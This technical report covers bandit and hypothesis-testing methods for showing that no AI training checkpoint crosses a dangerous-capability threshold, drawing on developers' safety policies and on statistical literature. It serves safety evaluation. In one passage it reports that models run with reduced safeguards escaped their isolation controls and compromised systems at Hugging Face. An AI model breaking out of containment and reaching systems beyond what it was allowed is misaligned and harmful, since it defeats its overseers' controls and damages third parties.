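# Screening AI Model Checkpoints Against a Danger Threshold with Bandit Methods

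## Checkpoints, danger thresholds and limited evaluation budgets

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Training produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the developer may want to show that none of them reaches a level of ability it has marked as dangerous. Every scored trial takes computing time and sometimes expert labour, so the number of trials is limited, and someone has to decide which checkpoint to test next and when to stop.

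Statisticians study this kind of choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Much of the theory is about winning as much as possible or finding the best machine. Good-arm identification is the more modest task of finding a machine whose average payout is at least a stated amount, or concluding that there is none. The developer's question has the same form, with checkpoints as the machines and test scores as the payouts. "None" is the harder answer to support because it needs evidence about every checkpoint on the list, whereas strong results from a single checkpoint can justify an alarm.

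### Where the candidates come from

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. A checkpoint is a copy of that file from one point in training. Engineers save checkpoints during pretraining, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text, partly so that a hardware failure doesn't erase weeks of work. Post-training then combines fine-tuning on chosen examples with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Teams save checkpoints during this stage too, and they train separate branches of the model, such as one on a data mixture for coding and another on a mixture for conversation. Four branches with five checkpoints each already produce twenty candidates.

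Other variants exist mainly for testing. A *helpful-only* version follows instructions without the refusals that a developer trains into its public product. Testers want one because a score may not distinguish a refusal from a failure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report by the leading developers' industry body, lists refusals among the reasons a capable model may score low. OpenAI has tested such versions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI found its deep research tool, before safety mitigations, close to giving novices real help with known biological threats.

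Such versions can do damage even if they never reach the public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that the company ran with reduced safeguards so that it could fully test their cyber abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A list of candidates that included only the version meant for release would have left those models out.

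The Frontier Model Forum points out that benchmarks may provide little information about a model before fine-tuning. A low score from an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless. The strength of the evidence from any low score depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

### A score in place of a danger

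Developers mostly describe danger thresholds in words. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Nobody can test for that directly, so evaluators use proxies, and the Frontier Model Forum describes several. Evaluators can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that they already judged safe enough. They can pick a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies it. They can also have novices simulate part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

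For any test, somebody has to choose a *threshold*, written θ, which is the average score at or above which a checkpoint counts as dangerous. A *crossing checkpoint* is one whose true average is at or above θ.

Published policies seldom give a numerical danger threshold. METR found in December 2025 that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the other companies, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft had deliberately chosen qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI pushes towards numbers by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 is looser and requires large developers to publish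 how they define and assess their thresholds.

Some danger thresholds cannot be expressed as a score. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress runs at twice its expected pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Repeated trials on a single checkpoint cannot measure that. Bandit methods apply when a developer has a repeatable test and a number to compare the score with. They take both as given, so they cannot show how well the score tracks the danger.

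### When developers test, and what a crossing sets off

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set out when or how often the company would evaluate its models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their policies since METR's comparison.

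Anthropic's older rules came close to a schedule for testing checkpoints. According to the changelog in its policy, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment every three months until October 2024. It then changed the requirement to one assessment for every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms) or every six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic made the change because testing effort was limited and the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In the same revision, it replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

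A rewrite in February 2026 made testing less tied to particular models. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all public models, along with internal ones whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models did. In the second case, it has 30 days to do so. Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, a step its *Risk Report* (2026) covers.

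Anthropic now commits to less when a model crosses a threshold. Its original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The current policy pairs each threshold with protections that the company plans to have. It promises delay only for models that cross the automated-research threshold, and only in one of two situations: Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match them. The company can still choose to stop at other times. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*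 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. Intermediate checkpoints matter in their own right because the Critical obligation can begin partway through a training run.

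On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that the evidence on Astra and the Hugging Face break-in had prompted the company to pause RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It still released Astra on September 3, with the stronger protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

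Crossing the threshold therefore raised the standard of protection but did not keep the model off the market. The August 7 announcement is more relevant to screening, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra crossed the threshold, before it had shown that it did. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in February, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Anthropic (2026) added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

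Checks during training are also becoming more important. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts risks into tiers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework commits OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do. A result for last month's checkpoint may therefore not cover this month's. Yet Anthropic's policy, for example, does not specify how many checkpoints to test or how many trials each should get.

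### The bandit model

Suppose a developer has K checkpoints, called *arms* in bandit terminology. A *run* is one scored trial of a checkpoint. Checkpoint i has an unknown true score μᵢ, the average it would get over infinitely many runs. The developer picks a checkpoint, runs it once, sees the score and picks again, until it decides to stop or has used its budget of T runs. In the simplest version, runs are independent and each ends in a pass or a fail, so μᵢ is a success rate.

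Sampling noise can make a checkpoint appear to be on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a checkpoint with a true success rate of 0.3 has about a 15% chance of passing five or more of ten runs and appearing to have crossed it. There is also about a 17% chance that a checkpoint with a true rate of 0.6 will pass four or fewer and look harmless. A checkpoint's *gap*, Δᵢ = |μᵢ − θ|, is the distance between its true average and the threshold. The smaller the gap, the more runs it takes to tell which side of the threshold the checkpoint is on.

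An *upper confidence bound* turns an observed average into a cautious statement about the true one. If a checkpoint has passed a share p̂ of its n runs, one standard bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, is

U = p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here δ is the risk of error that the developer will accept. If the developer fixed n beforehand, the chance that the true average exceeds U is at most δ, whatever that average is. With 3 passes in 10 runs and δ = 0.05, U is about 0.69, so a true average of 0.5 or more remains possible. With 30 passes in 100 runs and the same δ, U falls to about 0.42, and the developer can conclude that the checkpoint's true average is below 0.5. A lower confidence bound works the same way in the other direction and can support an alarm. Both bounds apply only to a single checkpoint and a number of runs chosen in advance. A developer who watches many checkpoints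 and uses the results to decide when to stop needs wider bounds.

Two errors are possible. A *missed crossing* means answering "none" when some checkpoint does cross. A *false alarm* means naming a checkpoint that does not cross, even if another on the list does. A false alarm causes delay and extra testing, whereas a missed crossing sends a dangerous checkpoint onward with a statement that it is safe. This report therefore uses *clearance* only for an answer of "none" given with a bound δ on the chance of a missed crossing that holds whatever the true averages are, and treats "none" without such a bound as only a best guess.

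The bandit literature calls an arm whose average is at or above the threshold a "good arm", because a high average there usually means something desirable, such as a drug that works or an advertisement that sells. Here a good arm is a dangerous checkpoint, and the developer hopes to find none. This difference matters when reading claims about speed, because a method that finds a good arm quickly may not be quick to show that there is none.

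Bandit methods also differ in what they hold fixed. A *fixed-budget method* uses a preset number of runs and is designed to keep its error small. A *fixed-confidence method* runs until its error is at most a preset δ. An *anytime method* needs no preset budget and always has a current answer with a bound on its error. *Uniform sampling* is the simple, non-adaptive alternative, which gives every checkpoint the same number of runs. A more complex adaptive rule is worth using only if it performs better than uniform sampling.

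### A running example

A developer has 20 checkpoints and a pass/fail test. The developer sets the danger threshold at θ = 0.5 and accepts an error risk of δ = 0.05. The true success rates follow one of three patterns, but the developer does not know which.

| Case | True success rates | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | One checkpoint at 0.4, nineteen at 0.1 | None crosses |
| B | All twenty at 0.4 | None crosses |
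| C | One checkpoint at 0.7, nineteen at 0.4 | The checkpoint at 0.7 crosses |

In case A, most checkpoints are clearly weak and only one deserves a closer look. In case B, every checkpoint is equally close to the threshold, so none stands out for closer testing. In case C, one checkpoint does cross the threshold, but a short test could easily make any of the other nineteen appear to cross it too.

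## Stating what is to be shown: no checkpoint above the threshold

A developer could ask several similar-sounding questions about the 20 checkpoints in the running example. Bandit researchers treat these questions as separate problems. A method designed for one can waste runs on another, or return an answer that isn't enough to clear the checkpoints.

### Four questions about the same checkpoints

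*Best-arm identification* is the search for the checkpoint with the highest true average, and it involves no threshold. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) describes it as the most popular problem of this kind.

*Thresholding* means placing every checkpoint on its correct side of θ. One misplaced checkpoint makes the whole answer wrong.

In *good-arm identification*, the method returns either one checkpoint that crosses the threshold or "none". Li and Cheung (2026) call this task 1-identification in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017) describes an earlier version, in which the method returns good arms (here, checkpoints that cross the threshold) one at a time, then a null answer once none remain.

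*Positivity*, or *bad-arm existence*, is the problem of deciding only whether any checkpoint crosses the threshold. Degenne reverses the direction and asks whether every component of a system meets a minimum standard or at least one falls short.

| Question | Possible answers for 20 checkpoints | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is best? | 20 | The one at 0.4 | A twenty-way tie | The one at 0.7 |
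| Which ones cross? | 1,048,576 | None | None | Only the one at 0.7 |
| Name one that crosses, or say "none" | 21 | None | None | The one at 0.7 |
| Does any cross? | 2 | No | No | Yes |

In Case B, all twenty checkpoints tie at 0.4, so a best-arm identification method, which looks for a single winner, could run forever even though every checkpoint is well below the threshold. One way to adapt the method is to add an imaginary checkpoint whose score is always exactly θ. If the imaginary checkpoint wins, none of the real ones crosses the threshold. Li and Cheung report that this is inefficient, because a screen doesn't need confident comparisons between checkpoints. If two checkpoints had true rates of 0.70 and 0.71, a best-arm method would use most of its runs to separate them, although either one would justify an alarm.

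A developer might also try to find the strongest checkpoint and test only that one against the threshold. The result would then depend on picking the right checkpoint, which requires evidence about all the others.

Thresholding also demands too much. In case C, a screen can stop once it has strong evidence against the checkpoint at 0.7, while a thresholding method still has to classify the other nineteen as above or below the threshold. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) describes thresholding as strictly harder than the existence question. Thresholding is the right problem for a developer who wants to sort the whole list and keep the safe checkpoints.

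The two remaining problems, existence and good-arm identification, are the same when the answer is "none" and differ only in whether an alarm has to name a checkpoint. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) points out that a method can detect a crossing without locating it. If the average over all runs, pooled across checkpoints, is reliably above the threshold, at least one checkpoint must be above it too. Pooling would not help in case C under uniform sampling, because the pooled average is only 0.415. Tabata and colleagues also found that, as δ becomes very small, the minimum number of runs is the same for both tasks. A developer therefore gains little by asking only whether a crossing exists, and it needs to know which checkpoint to lock down, so a safety screen is a good-arm identification problem.

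### What the evidence has to reject

A statistical test starts by assuming a *null hypothesis* and rejects it only when the data would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true. When data are scarce, the test usually fails to reject the null, so the choice of null matters a great deal.

Suppose the developer takes "none crosses" as the null hypothesis, gives each checkpoint ten runs, and wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm across the list. A standard test that divides the 5% equally among the twenty checkpoints raises an alarm only if one of them passes all ten runs. In case C, the dangerous checkpoint, at 0.7, does so about 3% of the time, so the developer would find "no significant evidence of danger" in about 97% of screens. With one run per checkpoint, the test could never raise an alarm.

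Medical statisticians know this problem from trials meant to show that two treatments work equally well. Wellek and Blettner emphasise in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials* that a negative result in a traditional test is not enough to prove equivalence.

A clearance has to reject the opposite null, "at least one checkpoint crosses". Weak data then leave the developer without a clearance.

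Often the data will be too weak to reject either hypothesis. The answer for the list is then *undecided*, which was roughly OpenAI's position on Astra in August 2026.

Bandit theory often leaves out the answer "undecided". In Degenne's definitions, a fixed-budget method must give one of the permitted answers when its runs are used up, and a fixed-confidence method keeps sampling until it can give one reliably. A developer with both a strict δ and a finite budget needs "undecided" as a third option. The developer also needs a rule for what to do after that result, because treating "undecided" as "none" would repeat the original mistake. A screen that always returned "undecided" would never make an error, so the developer should also check how often a proposed screen would clear the checkpoints when none crosses the threshold.

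### A margin below the threshold

Checkpoints close to θ are also hard to classify, because the number of runs needed grows without limit as the gap shrinks. No amount of testing can reliably distinguish a true rate of exactly 0.5 from one just below it. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assumption. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (Jourdan and Réda, 2023), for example, assumes that no arm's average equals the threshold.

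Tabata and colleagues use two thresholds instead, θ_L and a higher one, θ_U. An arm is positive if its average is at least θ_U, negative if it is below θ_L, and neutral in between. The method must return "positive" if any arm is positive and "negative" if all arms are negative, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If the arm with the highest average is neutral, either result is acceptable.

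Their method keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound for each arm. It returns "positive" as soon as one arm's lower bound reaches θ_L, and it stops sampling an arm once its upper bound falls below θ_U. If it eliminates every arm, it returns "negative". An arm can stay unresolved only while its lower bound is below θ_L and its upper bound is at or above θ_U. Testing has to end because no arm can meet both conditions once the distance between its bounds is smaller than the margin.

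For a safety screen, θ_U should equal the danger threshold θ, with the whole margin below it, so that the guarantee against a missed crossing covers every checkpoint at or above θ. In the thresholding literature, the margin normally extends to both sides of θ, so a method could clear a checkpoint slightly above θ without violating its guarantee.

The margin allows more false alarms. An alarm now means that a checkpoint is probably at or above θ_L, but the checkpoint may still be below θ. If the developer in case B chose θ_L = 0.3, the method could name one of the harmless checkpoints at 0.4. With θ_L at 0.45, naming one of them would count as an error, but the method would need more runs. Tabata and colleagues' formula gives a worst case, with 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, of 550 runs per checkpoint for a margin of 0.2 and about 11,200 for a margin of 0.05.

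These are upper limits, and typical numbers are lower. In simulations with 100 arms, δ = 0.01 and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, the method needed an average of 427 runs to settle an arm at 0.4, in the middle of the margin, while conventional confidence bounds needed 889. For an arm at 0.2, the averages were 63 and 107.

### Why clearing the whole list needs no correction

Clearing the whole list of checkpoints does not require stricter individual tests, even though testing many things usually does, because each test is another chance to be wrong.

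Let the developer test each checkpoint separately, with at most a δ chance of clearing it if it crosses, and answer "none" only if all K tests clear their checkpoints. Now suppose that at least one checkpoint does cross, and call one such checkpoint j. The developer doesn't know which one j is, but the true averages determine it before any testing starts. The answer "none" requires the test on j to clear j, along with everything else. Therefore

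P(all K cleared) ≤ P(j cleared) ≤ δ.

The other tests can only make a wrong "none" less likely. The bound does not depend on the number of checkpoints, and the tests do not have to be independent.

Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, because the null hypothesis is a union ("checkpoint 1 crosses, or checkpoint 2 crosses, or...") and the developer rejects it only in the intersection of the K rejection regions, where every checkpoint's test rejects. The method comes from industrial quality control, where a product may have to meet several standards at once. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1982), Berger proposed accepting such a product only if it passes a separate test for each standard. This achieves exactly the chosen *consumer's risk*, the chance of accepting a product that fails a standard.

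Each test's error probability must stay at or below δ under the sampling rule the developer uses, so the Hoeffding bound from the previous section is valid under uniform sampling with a preset number of runs but not under an adaptive rule. Suppose each of the 20 checkpoints gets 500 runs, or 10,000 in total, and δ = 0.05. The bound then clears any checkpoint with at most 222 passes. In case A, the developer obtains a clearance about 98% of the time. In case B, each checkpoint also has about a 98% chance of being cleared, but all twenty must be cleared, which happens only about two times in three. A longer list therefore makes a clearance harder to obtain but no less trustworthy.

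The overall error rate is often well below δ. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests whose null hypotheses are both true. The chance of wrongly rejecting both is the square of the individual error rate, or 0.25% if each test has a 5% error rate. According to *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), researchers may use this slack to loosen the individual tests and compensate for the method's low power.

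A safety screen should not do this. If the strongest checkpoint in case A were at exactly 0.5 instead of 0.4, the other nineteen would almost certainly be cleared, so the chance of a missed crossing would be essentially the error rate of one test. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves more generally that the combined error can reach the full individual rate when all the other tests are nearly certain to reject. A developer who loosened each test to 10% could therefore have a 10% risk of a missed crossing, and could not know beforehand whether its list was one where the combined error stays below the individual rate.

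### Where a correction is needed

If no checkpoint is above the threshold, a false alarm about any one of them makes the answer wrong. With twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which gives each of the K tests a risk of δ/K, here 0.25%, so that the risks add up to at most δ.

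Both rules come up in product teams' online experiments. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) divides the error rate among the metrics when improvement on any one counts as success, but leaves it undivided when a change must avoid harm on every metric.

Tabata and colleagues use the same asymmetry in their confidence bounds, allowing a risk of δ for wrongly clearing a positive arm and δ/K for wrongly flagging a negative one. Jourdan and Réda use δ/K in both directions. Under their stricter rule, a single δ covers every possible mistake, including naming the wrong checkpoint when another one crosses the threshold. A developer who sets separate limits for missed crossings and false alarms doesn't need the stricter rule for clearing. With 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound requires twice as many runs at δ/K as at δ to clear a checkpoint with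 the same pass rate.

The exemption for clearing no longer applies once the developer acts on individual results, for example by releasing each checkpoint as soon as its own test clears it. If m checkpoints are above the threshold, each has up to a δ chance of being wrongly cleared, and the chance that at least one is can be as high as mδ. With three such checkpoints, each tested at 5%, the risk could reach 15%. The developer does not know m, so to keep the overall risk within δ it has to plan for m = K and test each checkpoint at δ/K.

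A partial result has the same problem. If 17 of the 20 tests clear their checkpoints, the intersection-union argument does not support dropping the other three and announcing a clearance for the rest, because the test results determined which checkpoints stayed on the list. The developer can make such a claim if it tested each checkpoint at δ/K from the start. It can also remove checkpoints before testing begins, for reasons unrelated to their scores, and then clear the shorter list at δ.

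*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that inconsistent corrections often result from applying a joint error rate to claims about individual hypotheses. On this view, a researcher who uses one test for one claim needs no correction, however many other tests are under way. That is sound if the developer chose one checkpoint in advance as its only candidate for release, but not if it tests twenty and releases whichever one passes. If all twenty were above the threshold, and each had up to a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%.

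### Being right and being able to prove it

A method can reach the correct answer long before it has enough evidence to prove it. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) illustrates this with a row of n locations, each containing a 0 or a 1. If all the ones come before all the zeros, a binary search finds the changeover in about log₂ n measurements, which is ten for a row of 1,024. Someone who only guessed that the row had this pattern would also reach the right answer after ten measurements, but would have to measure all 1,024 locations to prove it. Similarly, a developer who assumes that ability never falls during training could test only the last checkpoint of a run. The developer might well be right about the earlier checkpoints, but would not have shown that the assumption holds.

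Katz-Samuels and Jamieson distinguish two ways of counting samples. *Verifiable sample complexity* is the number a method needs before it can stop and return an answer that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. *Unverifiable sample complexity* is the number after which the method's current answer is correct and stays correct, with probability at least 1 − δ. The method does not detect when it reaches this second point, which is identified only in the mathematical analysis.

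The difference can be large when many arms are good. If m of n arms are good, a random selection of about n/m arms will probably include one, so a method may find a good arm without sampling most of them. In a simulation based on 9,061 entries to a *New Yorker* caption contest, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's method settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than a standard method. The standard method needed several million samples to certify a caption, even one that might have been far from the best.

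They conclude that designers should aim for low unverifiable complexity. That is reasonable for captions, or for a search for promising genes, since a good candidate is useful without a certificate, but a developer seeking clearance needs the certificate. The unverifiable count is also nearly meaningless for the answer "none", because a method could output "none" before its first run and change its answer only on strong evidence of a crossing. In cases A and B, it would be right from the start with no evidence.

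Fixed-budget guarantees have a related weakness. The error of a fixed-budget method depends on the true averages, whereas a fixed-confidence method's δ holds whatever they are. Jourdan and Réda prove an error bound for their adaptive method, APGAI, that shrinks exponentially with the number of runs divided by H₁, the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all checkpoints. The developer would have to know the gaps Δᵢ to calculate this bound. With 11,000 runs, it is about 4% in case A. If the strongest checkpoint were at 0.51 instead of 0.4, the bound would exceed 100% and be useless.

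Jourdan and Réda's uniform sampling baseline returns "none" whenever no observed average is above θ. With 500 runs per checkpoint, it would almost certainly return "none" in case A, where that is correct. If the strongest checkpoint were at 0.51, it would still return "none" about a third of the time, missing a crossing each time. The clearance test described earlier, applied to the same 10,000 runs, would wrongly clear that list about 0.2% of the time and almost always return "undecided".

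## Planning the budget: how many runs it takes to show absence

Before starting any runs, a developer can estimate how many a clearance will require and whether any method could reach one within the budget. The simplest estimate is for a single checkpoint that fails every run.

### The floor for one checkpoint

Call a failed run *clean*, since it shows no sign of the dangerous ability. If a checkpoint's true success rate is exactly θ, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. A rule that clears the checkpoint after n clean runs has that chance of missing a crossing, and a smaller chance if the true rate is above θ. To keep the risk within δ, the developer needs

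(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ δ.

For δ = 0.05, the smallest numbers of runs are as follows.

| Threshold θ | Clean runs for one checkpoint | Clean runs for 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 580 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 5,980 |

The last column simply multiplies by 20, because clearing a whole list needs no correction for the number of tests.

The same formula shows how little a short test can establish. After n clean runs, the developer can conclude only that the true rate is below 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this bound is about 26% for ten runs and close to 3/n for larger n, an approximation medical statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of the fact that seeing no events does not justify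 concluding that the risk is zero.

A cleverer rule cannot reduce the number of runs needed. The proof in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) compares two sources of data that can produce the same constant sample. Suppose one checkpoint never passes and another passes slightly more often than θ. As long as every run fails, the two look identical, so a rule that clears the first will also clear the second whenever the second fails every time. The argument also covers rules with adaptive stopping times and rules that use randomness. It rules out relying on a textbook confidence interval too, because the interval's width depends on how much the observed scores vary, and if all the scores are zero, the width is zero. A developer who trusted that interval could clear a checkpoint after one failed run.

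The Hoeffding bound used earlier is valid here, but it requires far more runs than necessary when the threshold is low. At θ = 0.5 it requires 6 clean runs, compared with 5 for the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound. At θ = 0.01 it requires 14,979, compared with 299, because it allows for far more variation than a test with rare passes can show. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact bound to harmful outputs from language models. The exact bound also helps at higher thresholds. With 500 runs per checkpoint and θ = 0.5, it clears a checkpoint with up to 231 passes, compared with 222 under Hoeffding, which raises the chance of a clearance in case B from about two in three to about 96%.

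Harmless checkpoints may pass occasionally, and the plan should allow for it. At θ = 0.01, a developer who commits to 473 runs can clear a checkpoint that passes once. The developer has to make this commitment before testing, because planning 299 runs, seeing one pass and then extending the test to 473 would raise the risk of missing a crossing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same figure of 299 for adversarial prompts and a harm rate of 1%, assuming roughly independent trials. AdvBench, a public set of 520 such prompts, is large enough to supply that many trials. Kaur also calculates that a single harmful output among the 520 would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, since a 1% rate predicts about five.

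Testing for much rarer events takes too many runs to be practical. Showing that a rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a well-aligned model might produce an unsafe output, and ten samples per prompt would almost never reveal it. A low threshold can still be right for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can often try again. A checkpoint that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

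### A lower bound for the whole list

Most lists contain checkpoints that pass sometimes, at different rates. Kaufmann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average number of runs that covers this situation. It uses a measure of how informative a single run is. For pass/fail scores, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between two success rates x and y is

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

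The Kullback-Leibler divergence between rates x and y is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one run provides for x over y when x is the true rate. If y is a threshold of 0.5, a run provides 0.368 units of evidence on a checkpoint with a rate of 0.1 and 0.020 units on a checkpoint with a rate of 0.4, so a run on the first checkpoint is about 18 times as informative.

The bound also needs a measure of how much evidence the answer requires. Kaufmann and colleagues apply the same formula to the error risk and write the result as

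kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ),

which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05.

Their Lemma 1 concerns whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. Turned over, so that the danger lies above θ, it applies to any method that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true averages are. (It leaves out lists whose highest average is exactly θ.) The average number of runs, E[runs], must satisfy:

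- if no checkpoint crosses, E[runs] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) × Σᵢ 1/d(μᵢ, θ);
- if some checkpoint crosses, E[runs] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) × 1/d(μ_max, θ), where μ_max is the highest true average.

The number of runs needed to show absence is a sum over checkpoints. This can be shown by changing one checkpoint at a time, as Tabata and colleagues do to prove a similar bound for a test with a margin. Suppose no checkpoint crosses θ, so a valid method answers "none" at least 95% of the time. On a second list, identical except that checkpoint j has an average just above θ, the method may answer "none" at most 5% of the time. Only runs on checkpoint j can distinguish the two lists, because the other checkpoints behave identically on both. Changing the probability of "none" from 95% to 5% takes at least kl(δ, 1 − δ) units of evidence, and each run on j supplies d(μⱼ, θ) units on average, so j needs at least kl(δ,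 1 − δ)/d(μⱼ, θ) runs on average. The same argument applies to every other checkpoint, and a run on one provides no evidence about another, so the requirements add up.

The last step treats the checkpoints' averages as unrelated. A developer who could justify assuming that neighbouring checkpoints perform similarly would have fewer alternative lists to rule out and might need fewer runs.

Raising an alarm takes fewer runs than showing absence because one proven crossing is enough. For "none" to be correct, every checkpoint above θ would have to fall below it, including the strongest. A developer that already knew which checkpoint was strongest could use all its runs on that one.

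### What the running example costs

With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a checkpoint at 0.4 needs about 132 runs and a checkpoint at 0.1 needs about 7. These figures give the following minimum averages for the three cases.

| Case | Best possible allocation | Equal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| A: one at 0.4, nineteen at 0.1 | 268 | 2,630 |
| B: all twenty at 0.4 | 2,630 | 2,630 |
| C: one at 0.7, nineteen at 0.4 | 32 | 640 |

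In case A, the ideal plan uses about half its runs on the checkpoint at 0.4 and divides the rest among the nineteen weak ones. Uniform sampling has to continue until the strongest checkpoint has had the 132 runs it needs, and by then each weak checkpoint has also had 132, when 7 would have been enough. In case B, every checkpoint needs 132 runs, so the ideal plan is uniform sampling and an adaptive rule cannot save any runs.

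More generally, when no checkpoint crosses, the ratio between the cost of equal allocation and the lowest possible cost is

K × (largest 1/d(μᵢ, θ)) / Σᵢ 1/d(μᵢ, θ).

The ratio cannot exceed K. It approaches K when one checkpoint is close to θ and all others are so far below it that they need almost no runs. If all checkpoints are equally close to θ, the ratio is 1. In case A it is about 10.

The figure of 32 for case C assumes an oracle that knows which checkpoint is at 0.7. A developer without that knowledge also needs runs to find it. Kaufmann and colleagues derive a correction for this, but with 20 checkpoints it has no effect unless δ is below about 1 in 16,000. *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2025) gives a more useful result for lists with exactly one crossing arm. It proves that for at least one ordering of the arms, a valid method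 needs a number of runs proportional to the sum of 1/(μ_max − μᵢ)² over the other arms. In case C that sum is about 211. The theorem leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified and assumes normally distributed scores, so it doesn't give an exact count, but it suggests that 32 runs is far too few. Lists with several crossing checkpoints need a more complicated bound.

Searching adds less to the number of runs needed to show absence than to the number needed to find a dangerous checkpoint, because showing absence requires testing every checkpoint anyway. Li and Cheung (2026) describe the problem of showing absence as well studied, with several methods that match the lower bound on runs up to logarithmic factors.

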